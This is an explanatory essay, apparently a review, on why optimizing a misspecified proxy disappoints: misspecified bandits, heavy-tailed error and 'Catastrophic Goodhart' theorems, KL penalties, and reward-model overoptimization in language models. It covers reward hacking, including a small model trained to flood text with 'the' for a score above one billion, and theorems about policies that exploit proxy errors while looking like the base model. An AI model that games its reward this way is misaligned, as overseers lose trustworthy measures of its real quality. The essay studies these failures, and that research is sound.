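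Bansak and colleagues report no evidence of a winner's curse in their results. In seven of their ten analyses, the model's own estimate was lower than the AIPW estimate, though the ten analyses reuse two data sets and are far from independent. The intervals are too wide to rule out an exaggeration of several points. The results do count against the idea that the whole published gain was an illusion, and the narrower interval excludes zero.

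The simulation and the real data need not conflict. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models flatten differences between locations, capturing enough of a real pattern to find good placements but underestimating its size. The error X would then be negative on the chosen placements. In the simulation there was no real pattern, so every predicted gain was false. The same models' errors therefore depend partly on how strong the real pattern is, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone.

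### Noise and misfit compared

How does the disappointment grow if the company searches only some of the treatments? Let it use best-of-n, which here always picks the largest of n strengths drawn from the even spread. The average forecast is 0.995n/(n + 1), and integrating V over the distribution of the largest draw gives an average true value of

(1 − t₀ⁿ)/((n + 1)(1 − t₀)).

With t₀ = 0.99, this is 0.87 for n = 10, 0.63 for n = 100 and 0.10 for n = 1,000. The table compares these results with the earlier example of normal noise, in which value and error had equal variance.

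| | Fresh noise | Fixed misfit: the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| More data from the same source | Disappointment shrinks towards zero | The slope stays at 0.995 |
| Evaluating the choice with a model fitted to separate data | Removes the optimism | Repeats the error |
| Searching 1,000 options instead of 10: disappointment | Rises from 1.09 to 2.29 | Rises from 0.04 to 0.89 |
| Searching 1,000 options instead of 10: true value | Rises from 1.09 to 2.29 | Falls from 0.87 to 0.10 |
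| Measuring real outcomes of the chosen option | Right on average | Right on average, so it exposes the error |

At n = 10 the misfit would be easy to overlook, because it causes a disappointment of only 0.04, far less than the noise does. The chance that at least one draw falls beyond the peak is 10% with ten draws, but it is practically certain with 1,000. A model could therefore pass a pilot study that uses few draws and fail in a search that uses many.

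The first two rows explain why remedies for noise don't work on a fixed error. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) studies problems in which a decision's cost varies smoothly with the fitted parameters. It shows that when a company evaluates a decision on the same records it used to choose it, the resulting bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of records. The paper also gives a formula that removes most of this bias, even if the model behind the decision is misspecified. But if the company evaluates the decision with the fitted model instead of the records, there is a second gap, between the decision's cost under the true distribution and its cost under the closest distribution in the model, and more data don't close it.

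Iyengar and colleagues can estimate the gap because, in their problems, each record shows the outcome of every possible decision. A newsagent who knows yesterday's demand can work out the profit from stocking any number of papers. A refugee's record, by contrast, shows the outcome in only one of 43 cities. When outcomes for the untried options are missing, the analyst has to fill them in with a model, and optimization can then select for that model's errors.

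### Refitting on the chosen options

Real outcomes expose the error, so one remedy is to act on the forecast, record the result and refit the model. In the straight-line example, this corrects the forecast but not the choice.

Let w now be the share of records that come from t = 1, where the outcome is 0, while the rest still cover the range evenly. The new records add nothing to the average of tV, so it falls to (1 − w) × 0.995/3. The average of t² rises to (1 − w)/3 + w. The new slope is

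s = [0.995(1 − w)/3] / [(1 − w)/3 + w] = 0.995(1 − w)/(1 + 2w).

| Share of records at t = 1 | Forecast at t = 1 | Outcome | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.746 | 0 | 0.746 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.249 | 0 | 0.249 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.036 | 0 | 0.036 | 1 |

The slope stays positive for every w below 1, so the highest forecast is always at t = 1 and the company keeps choosing it. Suppose it starts with 1,000 evenly spread records and adds one after each choice. Over 10,000 choices, its total disappointment is about 1,140 and its total regret is 10,000. A manager who tracked only the gap between forecasts and results would see steady improvement.

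The repeated failures also make the model's forecasts worse elsewhere. At w = 0.5, the line forecasts 0.246 for t = 0.99, where the true value is 1. Because the line has a single slope, fitting the bad results at one end lowers the forecasts everywhere else.

Adding an intercept changes the company's choice without improving it. Once about a third of the records come from t = 1, the fitted line starts to slope downwards and the company switches to t = 0, which is also worth nothing. A straight line is always highest at one end of the range, so refitting it will never lead the company to choose 0.99.

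If the company kept a separate record for t = 1 and stopped using the line there, it would learn that value after one try. The line would then recommend t = 0.999, which is worth 0.1, and then perhaps 0.998, which is worth 0.2. The company would have to replace the line's predictions piece by piece over the last hundredth of the range, or adopt a model that can curve.

Economists have studied where such a process can settle. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a "personal equilibrium", in which a person fits a causal model to data that their own actions produce, and every action they take is optimal according to the fitted model. A company whose records all come from t = 1 would be in much the same position. Its line would be flat at zero, so t = 1 would look as good as any other choice, and every forecast would match the result exactly even though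 the company lost 1 on every decision.

A chooser that learns which of two models to trust can also settle on the worse action. In one simulation in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026), two actions have true average rewards of 0.6 and 0.2. One model assigns them 1 and −1, and the other assigns them −1 and 1, so both are wrong. The chooser updates its beliefs about which model is right and acts on them. The first action yields about 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to −1 and so favours the first model. The second yields about 0.2, which favours the second model for the same reason. Either model can therefore gain support from the action it recommends, and the chooser may become certain of either one. If it becomes certain of the second, it earns on average 0.4 less per round from then on than the first action would yield.

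The disappointment doesn't fade in this case, because both models' predictions are fixed. Someone who has settled on the second model expects 1 and gets 0.2 every time. This gap at least gives them a reason to look for a third model. The refitted line gives no such reason, because its forecasts improve.

### What misfit costs when the chooser keeps learning

In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks one of many options and sees a noisy reward only for the option picked. The usual goal is to keep total regret small, where regret is the expected reward lost by not picking the best option. In a successful method, total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round approaches zero. In a linear bandit, each option has d known features, and the chooser assumes that the average reward is a weighted sum of them. A news site might describe each article by a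 few hundred features and learn from clicks which ones matter. Assuming a weighted sum greatly reduces the exploration needed, because trying one article gives information about all the others.

Now suppose the assumption is slightly wrong, so that every option's true average reward lies within ε of some weighted sum. One might hope to find an option within about ε of the best. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, building on work by Simon Du and colleagues, show that this can be prohibitively expensive. In the worst case, an option within δ of the best takes at least

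½ exp[((d − 1)/8)(ε/δ)²]

trials on average, even without noise. The features in this worst case look unremarkable. Each option's features point in their own direction, almost at right angles to everyone else's, and randomly drawn features have a fair chance of behaving this way. A single good option can then hide within the misfit, and trying other options reveals nothing about where it is.

Finding an option further from the best takes far fewer trials. Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with d features, about 4d ln ln d + 16 well-chosen trials are enough to find an option within roughly 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. With 1,000 features, that is fewer than 8,000 trials for an option within about 91ε. The lower bound for an option within 2ε is about 18 trillion trials, provided there are enough options.

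The factor of √d comes from extrapolation. Least squares turns the rewards of the tried options into weights, and a forecast for an untried option recombines those weights. Each tried option contributes its own misfit of up to ε. In an unfavourable direction these contributions add up instead of cancelling, and with the best choice of trials their total can still reach about ε√d. In a bandit with noise, the resulting method has a total regret over n rounds of order

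√(dn ln k) + εn√d ln n,

where k is the number of options. The first term is the cost of learning, and its share per round fades. The second, the cost of misfit, doesn't fade and comes to about ε√d per round, apart from the logarithm.

Lattimore and colleagues contrast this with ordinary prediction, where new cases come from the same distribution as the data. There the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², where n is now the number of records, and no factor multiplies the misfit ε. A model with ε = 0.01 and 100 features can therefore have a typical error near 0.01 on such cases, while a chooser who maximizes over all options may lose ten times as much.

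These guarantees also require a bound on the worst error, not the average one. In the straight-line example the root mean squared error is 0.058, but no line through the origin comes within 0.50 of the truth at every treatment. The best compromise has a slope of 0.5025 and misses by that amount at both 0.99 and 1. With ε = 0.50 the guarantee allows a loss of more than 1, the largest loss possible, so it rules nothing out. An analyst who knew only that the line fitted well on average could not tell that the guarantee was uninformative.

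*Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) concludes that someone choosing between options who knows that a linear model is wrong, but has no bound on how wrong, is in effect no better off than someone without a model.

A single badly modelled option can be enough to cause lasting losses. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, consider any method whose regret on truly linear problems grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, T. On a linear problem with about √T options, such a method can pick inferior options only about √T times in total, so it must try at least one of them no more than a handful of times. If that option's reward were instead the highest of all, the method would still hardly ever try it, so it would be unlikely to detect the difference and would lose a roughly constant amount per round.

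In this proof, the model underrates the option it describes badly, so the chooser avoids that option and is never disappointed by it. Fixed misspecification can therefore lead the chooser either to pick an overrated option or to pass over a good one, and only the first mistake shows up in the results.

Ghosh and colleagues also show that a leading method, OFUL, can suffer constant losses with just two options and one feature. OFUL adds a bonus to options whose rewards are still uncertain, so that the chooser explores them. We can construct a similar example in which option A has a feature value of 1 and an average reward of −0.6, and option B has a feature value of 2 and an average reward of −0.5. Any mixture of results from the two gives a slope between −0.6 and −0.25. The predicted reward is the slope for A and twice the slope for B. Because the slope is negative, B always looks worse than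 A, although it is better. The bonus doesn't help for long, because results from either option make the chooser more certain of the same slope. As with the refitted line, more data improve the forecast for the option in use but don't change the choice.

They propose testing the linear model before relying on it. The chooser first samples a few options and checks whether the rewards of some predict the rewards of the others. If the check fails, the chooser drops the features and learns about each option separately, which finds the best one but takes much longer when there are many options. The test works when most options depart from the linear pattern, but it can't detect a single exception that the sample misses.

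Misfit does no lasting harm if it is small compared with the differences between options. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) give a threshold in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*. If the misfit is below about Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and any inferior one and d is the number of features, their method's total regret stays bounded with high probability, however long it runs. If the misfit is much larger, no method can learn efficiently in the worst case.

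Their method depends on refitting less, adding a result to the data only if the model was still uncertain about the option picked. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a method refits on every result, the same small errors enter the fit thousands of times, and the method has to widen its margin of uncertainty to allow for them. Leaving out the repeats keeps that margin small enough to separate the best option from the next best. If a treatment can take any strength from 0 to 1, however, some inferior strength is always almost as good as the best, so Δ is zero and the guarantee doesn't apply.

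## When does harder search stop improving the true goal?

Harder search improved the winner in the example with normal noise but made it much worse in the straight-line example. The outcome depends mainly on how often very large errors occur and whether they are more common among bad options than good ones.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre. A random quantity X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x, written P(X > x), eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, e^(sx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every s > 0. Otherwise, X is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, and so are power laws, in which P(X > x) is proportional to 1/xᵏ for some k > 0.

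A standard normal variable exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 draws, and 8 about once in 1.6 quadrillion. Under the heavy-tailed power law P(X > x) = 1/x³, X exceeds 4 about once in 64 draws, and 8 about once in 512. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024) gives wealth, financial returns and robot sensor errors as examples of heavy tails.

Suppose an option has a proxy score of 10, the sum of its true value V and an error X, which are independent draws from the same distribution. If both are standard normal, an even split of 5 and 5 has a probability density e²⁵ times that of a split of 10 and 0, because one draw of 10 is far rarer than two draws of 5. With exponential tails, every split is equally likely. With a heavy-tailed density proportional to e^(−√|x|), the lopsided split is 3.7 times as likely as the even one, and for a score of 100 it is 63 times as likely. Drake Thomas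 and Thomas Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, use this contrast to explain why a very high score usually reflects some value and some error when both are light-tailed, but almost entirely one or the other when both are heavy-tailed. If only the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score nearly always comes almost entirely from error.

The same effect shows up in an option's chance of scoring above a threshold u. An option with true value v passes if its error X exceeds u − v. So among the options that pass, the distribution of V is its ordinary distribution reweighted by P(X > u − v). The table shows how many times as likely an option is to pass if its true value is 1 rather than 0.

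| Threshold u | Normal error | Exponential error, mean 1 | Power-law error, P(X > x) = 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 2.72 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 2.72 | 1.37 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ | 2.72 | 1.03 |

With normal error, raising the threshold increasingly favours valuable options. With exponential error, their advantage stays the same as the threshold rises. With power-law error, their advantage disappears, so the options that pass a very high threshold are hardly better than a random sample.

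### Selecting everything above a threshold

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove one theorem for each extreme. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

- **Collapse.** The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for it. V must also have a much lighter tail than X, in the sense that tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1. Then E[V | U ≥ t] returns to the ordinary average E[V] as t rises.
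- **Unlimited gain.** V must have no upper bound, and the error's tail must fall faster than any exponential, so that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero. Then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit.

The proof of the collapse theorem divides the values of V into four ranges. Very low values contribute little because they are rare. For moderate values, the tail of X is so flat that the chance of passing the threshold is nearly the same for each value. In the remaining two ranges, passing the threshold requires either a fairly large V together with a fairly large X, or a V close to the threshold by itself, and both are much less likely than one huge error.

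Exponential error falls between the two theorems. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out the case where V is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Once the threshold is above 1, searching harder neither raises nor lowers the average true value of the options that pass, which stays at 0.81 if the error averages 0.2.

They also show that with a power-law error, the average true value first rises and then falls as selection gets stricter. Suppose V is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the error X is at least 0.05, with P(X > x) = (0.05/x)^2.5 for x ≥ 0.05. The proxy is highly correlated with V, at 0.97. The average true value is 0.50 over all options and 0.94 among the top 6% by proxy score, but it falls to 0.71 among the top one in 1,200 and 0.55 among the top one in 75,000.

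El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough lower limit of √(ρ⁻² − 1) on the fraction kept in such cases, where ρ is the ordinary correlation between proxy and goal. The limit is the top 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. In the example just given, the limit is the top 26%, although the true value keeps rising to about the top 6%. When the goal also follows a power law, they calculate that the decline starts far later than this limit. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, there is no decline, and the correlation among top scorers approaches 1.

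For lognormal error, their numerical results suggest that the true value rises, falls and then rises again. They could not prove this, and they warn that the computations may be unreliable. A second rise could not last, because the collapse theorem applies to a bounded goal with independent lognormal error.

Under independence, the collapse only takes the true value back to where it was before the search. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), Thomas and Kwa's second post, shows that selection can't do worse than a random choice in that case, because a more valuable option is always at least as likely to pass. Kwa and colleagues call the collapse "catastrophic". When a reader objected to the word, they replied that they had borrowed it from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill entirely after training on a new one.

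The theorems describe limits, but Kwa and colleagues found the decline in simulations at search sizes that are easy to reach. They drew up to 65,536 options and kept the one with the highest score, with true values that varied twice as much as the errors. When the errors were normal, the true value of the chosen option rose throughout. With lognormal or Student's t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it started to fall after 100 to 1,000 options in five of six combinations and peaked only near the end of the range in the sixth. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which is extremely heavy-tailed, search never helped noticeably.

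Normal errors can produce a heavy tail when some options are much noisier than others. *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the AI Safety Camp, gave every option a normal error but drew the error's standard deviation separately for each option, from an exponential distribution. The combined error's tail falls roughly as e^(−kx^(2/3)), for some constant k, and so is heavy. The expected true value was highest at moderate scores and fell back towards the average at very high ones. A company is in this position if it knows that some of its forecasts are much noisier than others but doesn't know which.

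### A KL penalty when the error is heavy-tailed

Engineers who tune a language model usually use a KL penalty, with weight β, instead of a threshold. They hope the penalty will keep the model where its scores are reliable.

If value and error are independent and have light enough tails, the best policy under the penalty achieves the same true value as if it had optimized V directly with the same β. This policy multiplies each option's base probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β)·e^(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. For a standard normal V, the average true value is 1/β. Kwa and colleagues state the general result that the average true value grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided V and X are independent and light-tailed, V is unbounded, and U is continuous. Strictly, this requires tails lighter than exponential. With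 exponential error of mean 1, the average of e^(U/β) is infinite for β ≤ 1, so no best policy exists.

With heavy-tailed error, no best policy exists for any β. Kwa and colleagues prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the base distribution and has a finite mean, then for any chosen score and any positive divergence, some policy has a higher average score and a lower divergence. They construct it by moving a small probability, proportional to 1/t, onto options that score above t. Suppose P(U > t) = 1/t³ and the new policy's score exceeds t with probability 10/t. The last column assumes that V is standard normal, so a divergence of D can't raise V's average by more than √(2D).

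| Cut-off t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence in nats | Gain in average score | Largest possible gain in average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | about 15 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | about 15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | about 15 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | about 15 | 0.02 |

The divergence shrinks because extreme scores are not very rare under the base distribution, so making them a little more common adds little to the divergence. A second theorem shows that the result in the last column holds in general. If V is light-tailed, its average returns to the base level as the divergence goes to zero. A third extends the construction to language models, assuming that each step only adds a token (a word or part of one) to the text and that the score depends only on the finished text. None of the three theorems requires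 independence.

So a policy can have a very high average score, a tiny penalty and almost no gain in true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* adds that such a policy would be hard to recognize from its outputs, because it behaves like the base model nearly all the time.

The theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, perhaps with real gains in V. They are more pessimistic when engineers hold the divergence near a fixed target, as some do. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors and how large those errors are. Once the average score is high, the most efficient way to raise it further is to exploit larger errors and let quality fall.

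They tested this in a deliberately extreme setting by training a small language model on a score that combined a measure of quality with a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". They adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later it wrote text full of them, and its score passed one billion. Capping the score would have prevented this, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show that it is common.

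### The tails of real reward models

A reward model is a program trained on human judgments to score a language model's outputs. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and another called Starling with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chatbot Llama 2. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but were still consistent with a light-tailed one.

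Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also used a search method that changes a text token by token to raise its Starling score. The best text it found scored only 2.24, against an average near zero, and was extraordinarily improbable under Llama. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score. With the same divergence, best-of-n would choose from about 1.7 million texts. In these models, then, the search did not find the extreme scores at low divergence that the theorem requires.

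This evidence is only partly reassuring. The measurements are of the score U, not the error X, though Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for both V and X to be heavy-tailed when their sum is not. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Gao and colleagues had also found that true quality eventually falls with more optimization, whereas it should keep rising if light tails were enough. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because reward models' errors are not independent of true value.

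### When the error depends on the goal

Critics of Thomas and Kwa's first post also objected to the independence assumption. One gave an example of an error unlike independent noise, pointing out that smiling faces usually indicate happy people but would not in a world full of lifeless copies of faces.

The error can fail to be independent of the true value V in ways that seem harmless. Kwa and colleagues take V to be standard normal, and give the error a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and no error at all otherwise. The proxy is right on average for every value of V, and exactly right for the best options. If every option had the larger error, the average true value would grow without limit as the threshold rose. In their example it stays bounded, because a very high score almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a large error. They give the limit as 0, but it is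 1, since an option with V near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass. With either limit, making the proxy more accurate for good options removes most of the benefit of search, because those options had won only by being overrated as often as the rest.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. They write M for the proxy, G for the goal and ξ for the error, so M = G + ξ is the same relation as U = V + X. In their first case G and ξ are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. For a high threshold m,

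E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 4 and b = 1, the goal makes up 80% of a high score if c = 0, 71% if c = 1 and all of it if c = −1. They assume that the goal varies more than the error (a > b), which guarantees a positive fraction. Without this assumption the fraction can be negative, but its numerator, a + c, is also the covariance of G and M over ordinary options, so in that case anyone who checked would see that the proxy tends to fall as the goal rises.

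Their second case is more troubling. The goal has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the errors as a whole follow a Pareto distribution, the standard power law: P(ξ > x) = (η/x)^(b − 1) for x above a minimum η. Here b is a shape parameter, not a variance, and a larger b means a lighter tail. Options with a low goal tend to have larger errors. More exactly, (ξ/η)^(b − 1) − 1 has an exponential distribution with mean 1/G. As the threshold rises,

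E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b − 1),

so the goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value.

With η = 1 and b = 4, the correlation between proxy and goal over ordinary options is 0.65, and moderate selection works well. Calculating the averages without the approximation shows how abruptly this changes as selection gets harder.

| Threshold m | Share of options kept | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | 1.00 |
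| 6 | 1 in 85 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 1 in 890 | 1.13 |
| 15 | 1 in 3,400 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.001 |

Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a threshold of 30, the average goal is about 0.001 for b = 3 but 0.00004 for b = 4. However, that threshold keeps one option in 900 for b = 3 and one in 27,000 for b = 4. In both cases the average goal roughly equals the share of options kept, so for the same degree of selection, the tail makes almost no difference here.

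They sort the possible outcomes into four cases, according to what happens as the threshold rises.

| Case | Correlation of proxy and goal above the threshold | Average goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum | Power-law goal, independent error with a lighter tail |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum | Normal goal and normal error |
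| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Evenly spread goal, independent power-law error |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum | Exponential goal, Pareto error that is larger when the goal is low |

In the benign case, the goal and the error are independent and standard normal, and the proxy is their sum. The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71 over all options but only 0.23 among those with a proxy score above 5. Those high-scoring options still have an average goal value of 2.68, compared with 0 over all options. A proxy can therefore be very useful for finding good candidates even if it doesn't rank the top ones well.

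El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used the same words differently, calling an effect weak if the correlation falls to about zero and strong if it becomes negative. The evenly spread goal with power-law error is therefore strong by their definition and weak by the later one. They also found a case worse than any of these examples, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance for every value of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is lower. Since the goal has no lower limit, the goal's average falls without limit as selection gets harder.

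### Regressional or extremal?

Thomas and Kwa classify the collapse under independent heavy-tailed error as regressional Goodhart, even though it appears only at extreme scores. This fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, in which only extremal Goodhart requires the relation between proxy and goal to change. With independent error, U = V + X holds everywhere, and X has the same distribution for every option. Search only makes the rare large errors more common among the options it picks. Thomas and Kwa say that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall, but that they were not trying to model it.

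Garrabrant's original *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates both regressional and extremal Goodhart with basketball. In the regressional example, a random seven-foot man is probably a worse player than the best player, who may be much shorter. The extremal example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, who owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. His extreme height came with a condition that is absent at ordinary heights. Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case is closer to the Wadlow example, because search leads to low-value options whose errors follow a different distribution.

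The taxonomy calls regressional Goodhart by far the most benign type and advises choosing the highest-scoring option anyway. That advice is sound for normal errors but not for heavy-tailed ones, where a moderate score can indicate a better option than a very high one. *Embedded Agency* suggests that Bayes' rule handles the regressional type. Ranking options by their posterior means would avoid those with suspiciously high scores, but only if the chooser knew the shape of the error's tail.

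### Why ordinary data can't settle the question

Suppose a company has checked the true values of 10,000 ordinary options and found standard normal errors, unrelated to value. All errors may be like that, or one option in a million may instead have an error of at least 10, drawn from a power law. Even if such options exist, there is a 99% chance that the company's records contain none, in which case the data look the same either way. Now suppose the company searches ten million options, whose true values are also standard normal. If all errors are normal, the winner has an average true value of about 3.7. If one option in a million has a huge error, about ten of the ten million do, and one of them almost certainly wins. The winner's average true value is then close to zero, which is a regressional failure.

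As an example of extremal failure, suppose that scores U are standard normal and that V = U in every record. The records are consistent with V = U everywhere, but also with V dropping to zero once U exceeds 6. Even a million records would have only about a 0.1% chance of including a score above 6, but an optimizer that constructs its options instead of sampling them may reach such scores directly.

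In the first example, the company could eventually find the rare errors by checking a few million ordinary options. In the second, if ordinary options never score above 6, no amount of ordinary data would help.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from results like these that nobody can tell in advance where further optimization will become harmful. They also suggest that the strong case is plausibly the default, but the theorems show only what follows from each kind of error, not which kind is common. Their claim about the turning point is better supported, because even true values measured during a moderate search may not give enough warning. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case with b = 4, a company that measured the goal among the top one in 85 options would find it 3.6 times the ordinary average. It would then have good reason to search harder, although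 the average goal among the top one in 3,400 is only 0.04.

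## What do experiments with learned reward models show?

Researchers can generate thousands of answers to one prompt with a language model, score them all and see how search changes the results, whereas a company rarely learns the true value of the options it turned down. The scores come from reward models, which engineers train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which is better. Training adjusts the two scores, s₁ and s₂, so that 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)) comes close to the probability that the first answer is better. Only the difference between the scores matters, so training doesn't determine any bias that the two scores share.

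Once training ends, a reward model always assigns the same score to a given prompt and answer, so the error in that score is fixed, even if part of it began as noise in the labels.

### A gold model in place of true value

Measuring small effects at many levels of search takes many human judgments, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to define true value. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote answers, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of them, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used best-of-n and reinforcement learning to search for answers with high proxy scores, and recorded the gold scores of the results.

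In these experiments, every reward model's scores were shifted to average zero over the untuned language model's answers. The proxy's average error over those answers is therefore zero, and the gap between proxy and gold scores after a search is the error that the search selected.

As search got harder, the gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the untuned model. The gold score closely followed

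d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted coefficients that depend on the proxy and the search method. This β is not the coefficient of a KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which corresponds to n of about 150. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

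Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. They used only results up to n = 1,000 to find the best-of-n formula, then tested it on searches up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the gold scores well.

Proxies with more parameters had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more pairs also degraded less under optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it affected the gold score much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

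### How far the curves support an extremal reading

Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to d, so they attribute the difference between that slope and α to regressional Goodhart. They expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of β. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

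Gao and colleagues' interpretation of α fits the earlier example with normal noise, in which the winner's score and true value both grew almost in proportion to d. Normal noise alone would give a nearly straight gold curve, with β close to zero, so the observed fall in the gold score must have another cause. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall. Independent heavy-tailed error does so when the goal's tail is lighter, and because this error is regressional, the cause need not be extremal. The interpretation of α is only approximate, because a straight line did not fit the proxy scores well.

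Best-of-n also doesn't go outside the training range in any simple sense, since its candidates come from the same language model that wrote the training answers. The 90,000 training pairs contain up to 180,000 answers, and about 180 would rank in the top thousandth for their prompts. The proxies were therefore trained on a few answers of the kind that best-of-1,000 picks. Reinforcement learning can go further outside the range, producing answers that the untuned model would almost never write. Yet at the same proxy score, the two methods gave broadly similar gold scores, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. This suggests that selection among ordinary answers is enough to cause much of the failure.

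The distinction matters for retraining. Suppose engineers split a reinforcement-learning run of total distance d into k rounds and train a new proxy on fresh labels before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the formula gives a final gold score β·d·ln k higher than that of a single run. This result is calculated from the fitted curve, not measured in an experiment. Gao and colleagues' interpretation is that fresh labels reduce the extremal loss but don't change the regressional loss.

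### Where the turning point comes from

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point beyond which more search lowers true reward the hacking threshold. For best-of-n, a single curve determines where it lies. Rank the base distribution's options by proxy score, and let Q(u) be the average true value of options at rank u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The rank of the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the average true value of the winner is

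∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what one more option adds:

∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is the chance that the first n options all rank below u and the new one ranks above it. It is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so a change in Q at the 99th percentile has the most influence at about n = 99. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, the true value is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which is highest at u = 12/13. The average true value of the option that best-of-n selects is highest at n = 12 and n = 13, which tie. As a share of the maximum true value, this average is 0.19 at n = 1 (a random option), 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, and 0.03 at n = 1,000.

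Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns, which depend on the slope of Q at each end of the ranking.

| Q among the lowest scores | Q among the highest scores | True value as search gets harder | Their name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises throughout | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises | Reward grokking |
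| Falls | Falls | Falls throughout | Immediate decline |

Their theorem states that the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this is not always true. Suppose Q is 1 between the 50th and 99th percentiles and again in the top 0.01%, and 0 everywhere else. The winner's true value averages 0.49 at n = 1, 0.93 at n = 6, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.63 at n = 10,000, so the curve turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove a correct version, in which the curve has no more turning points than Q. A company that sees true value start to fall can therefore conclude that it has passed the best n only if it has reason to think that Q turns just once.

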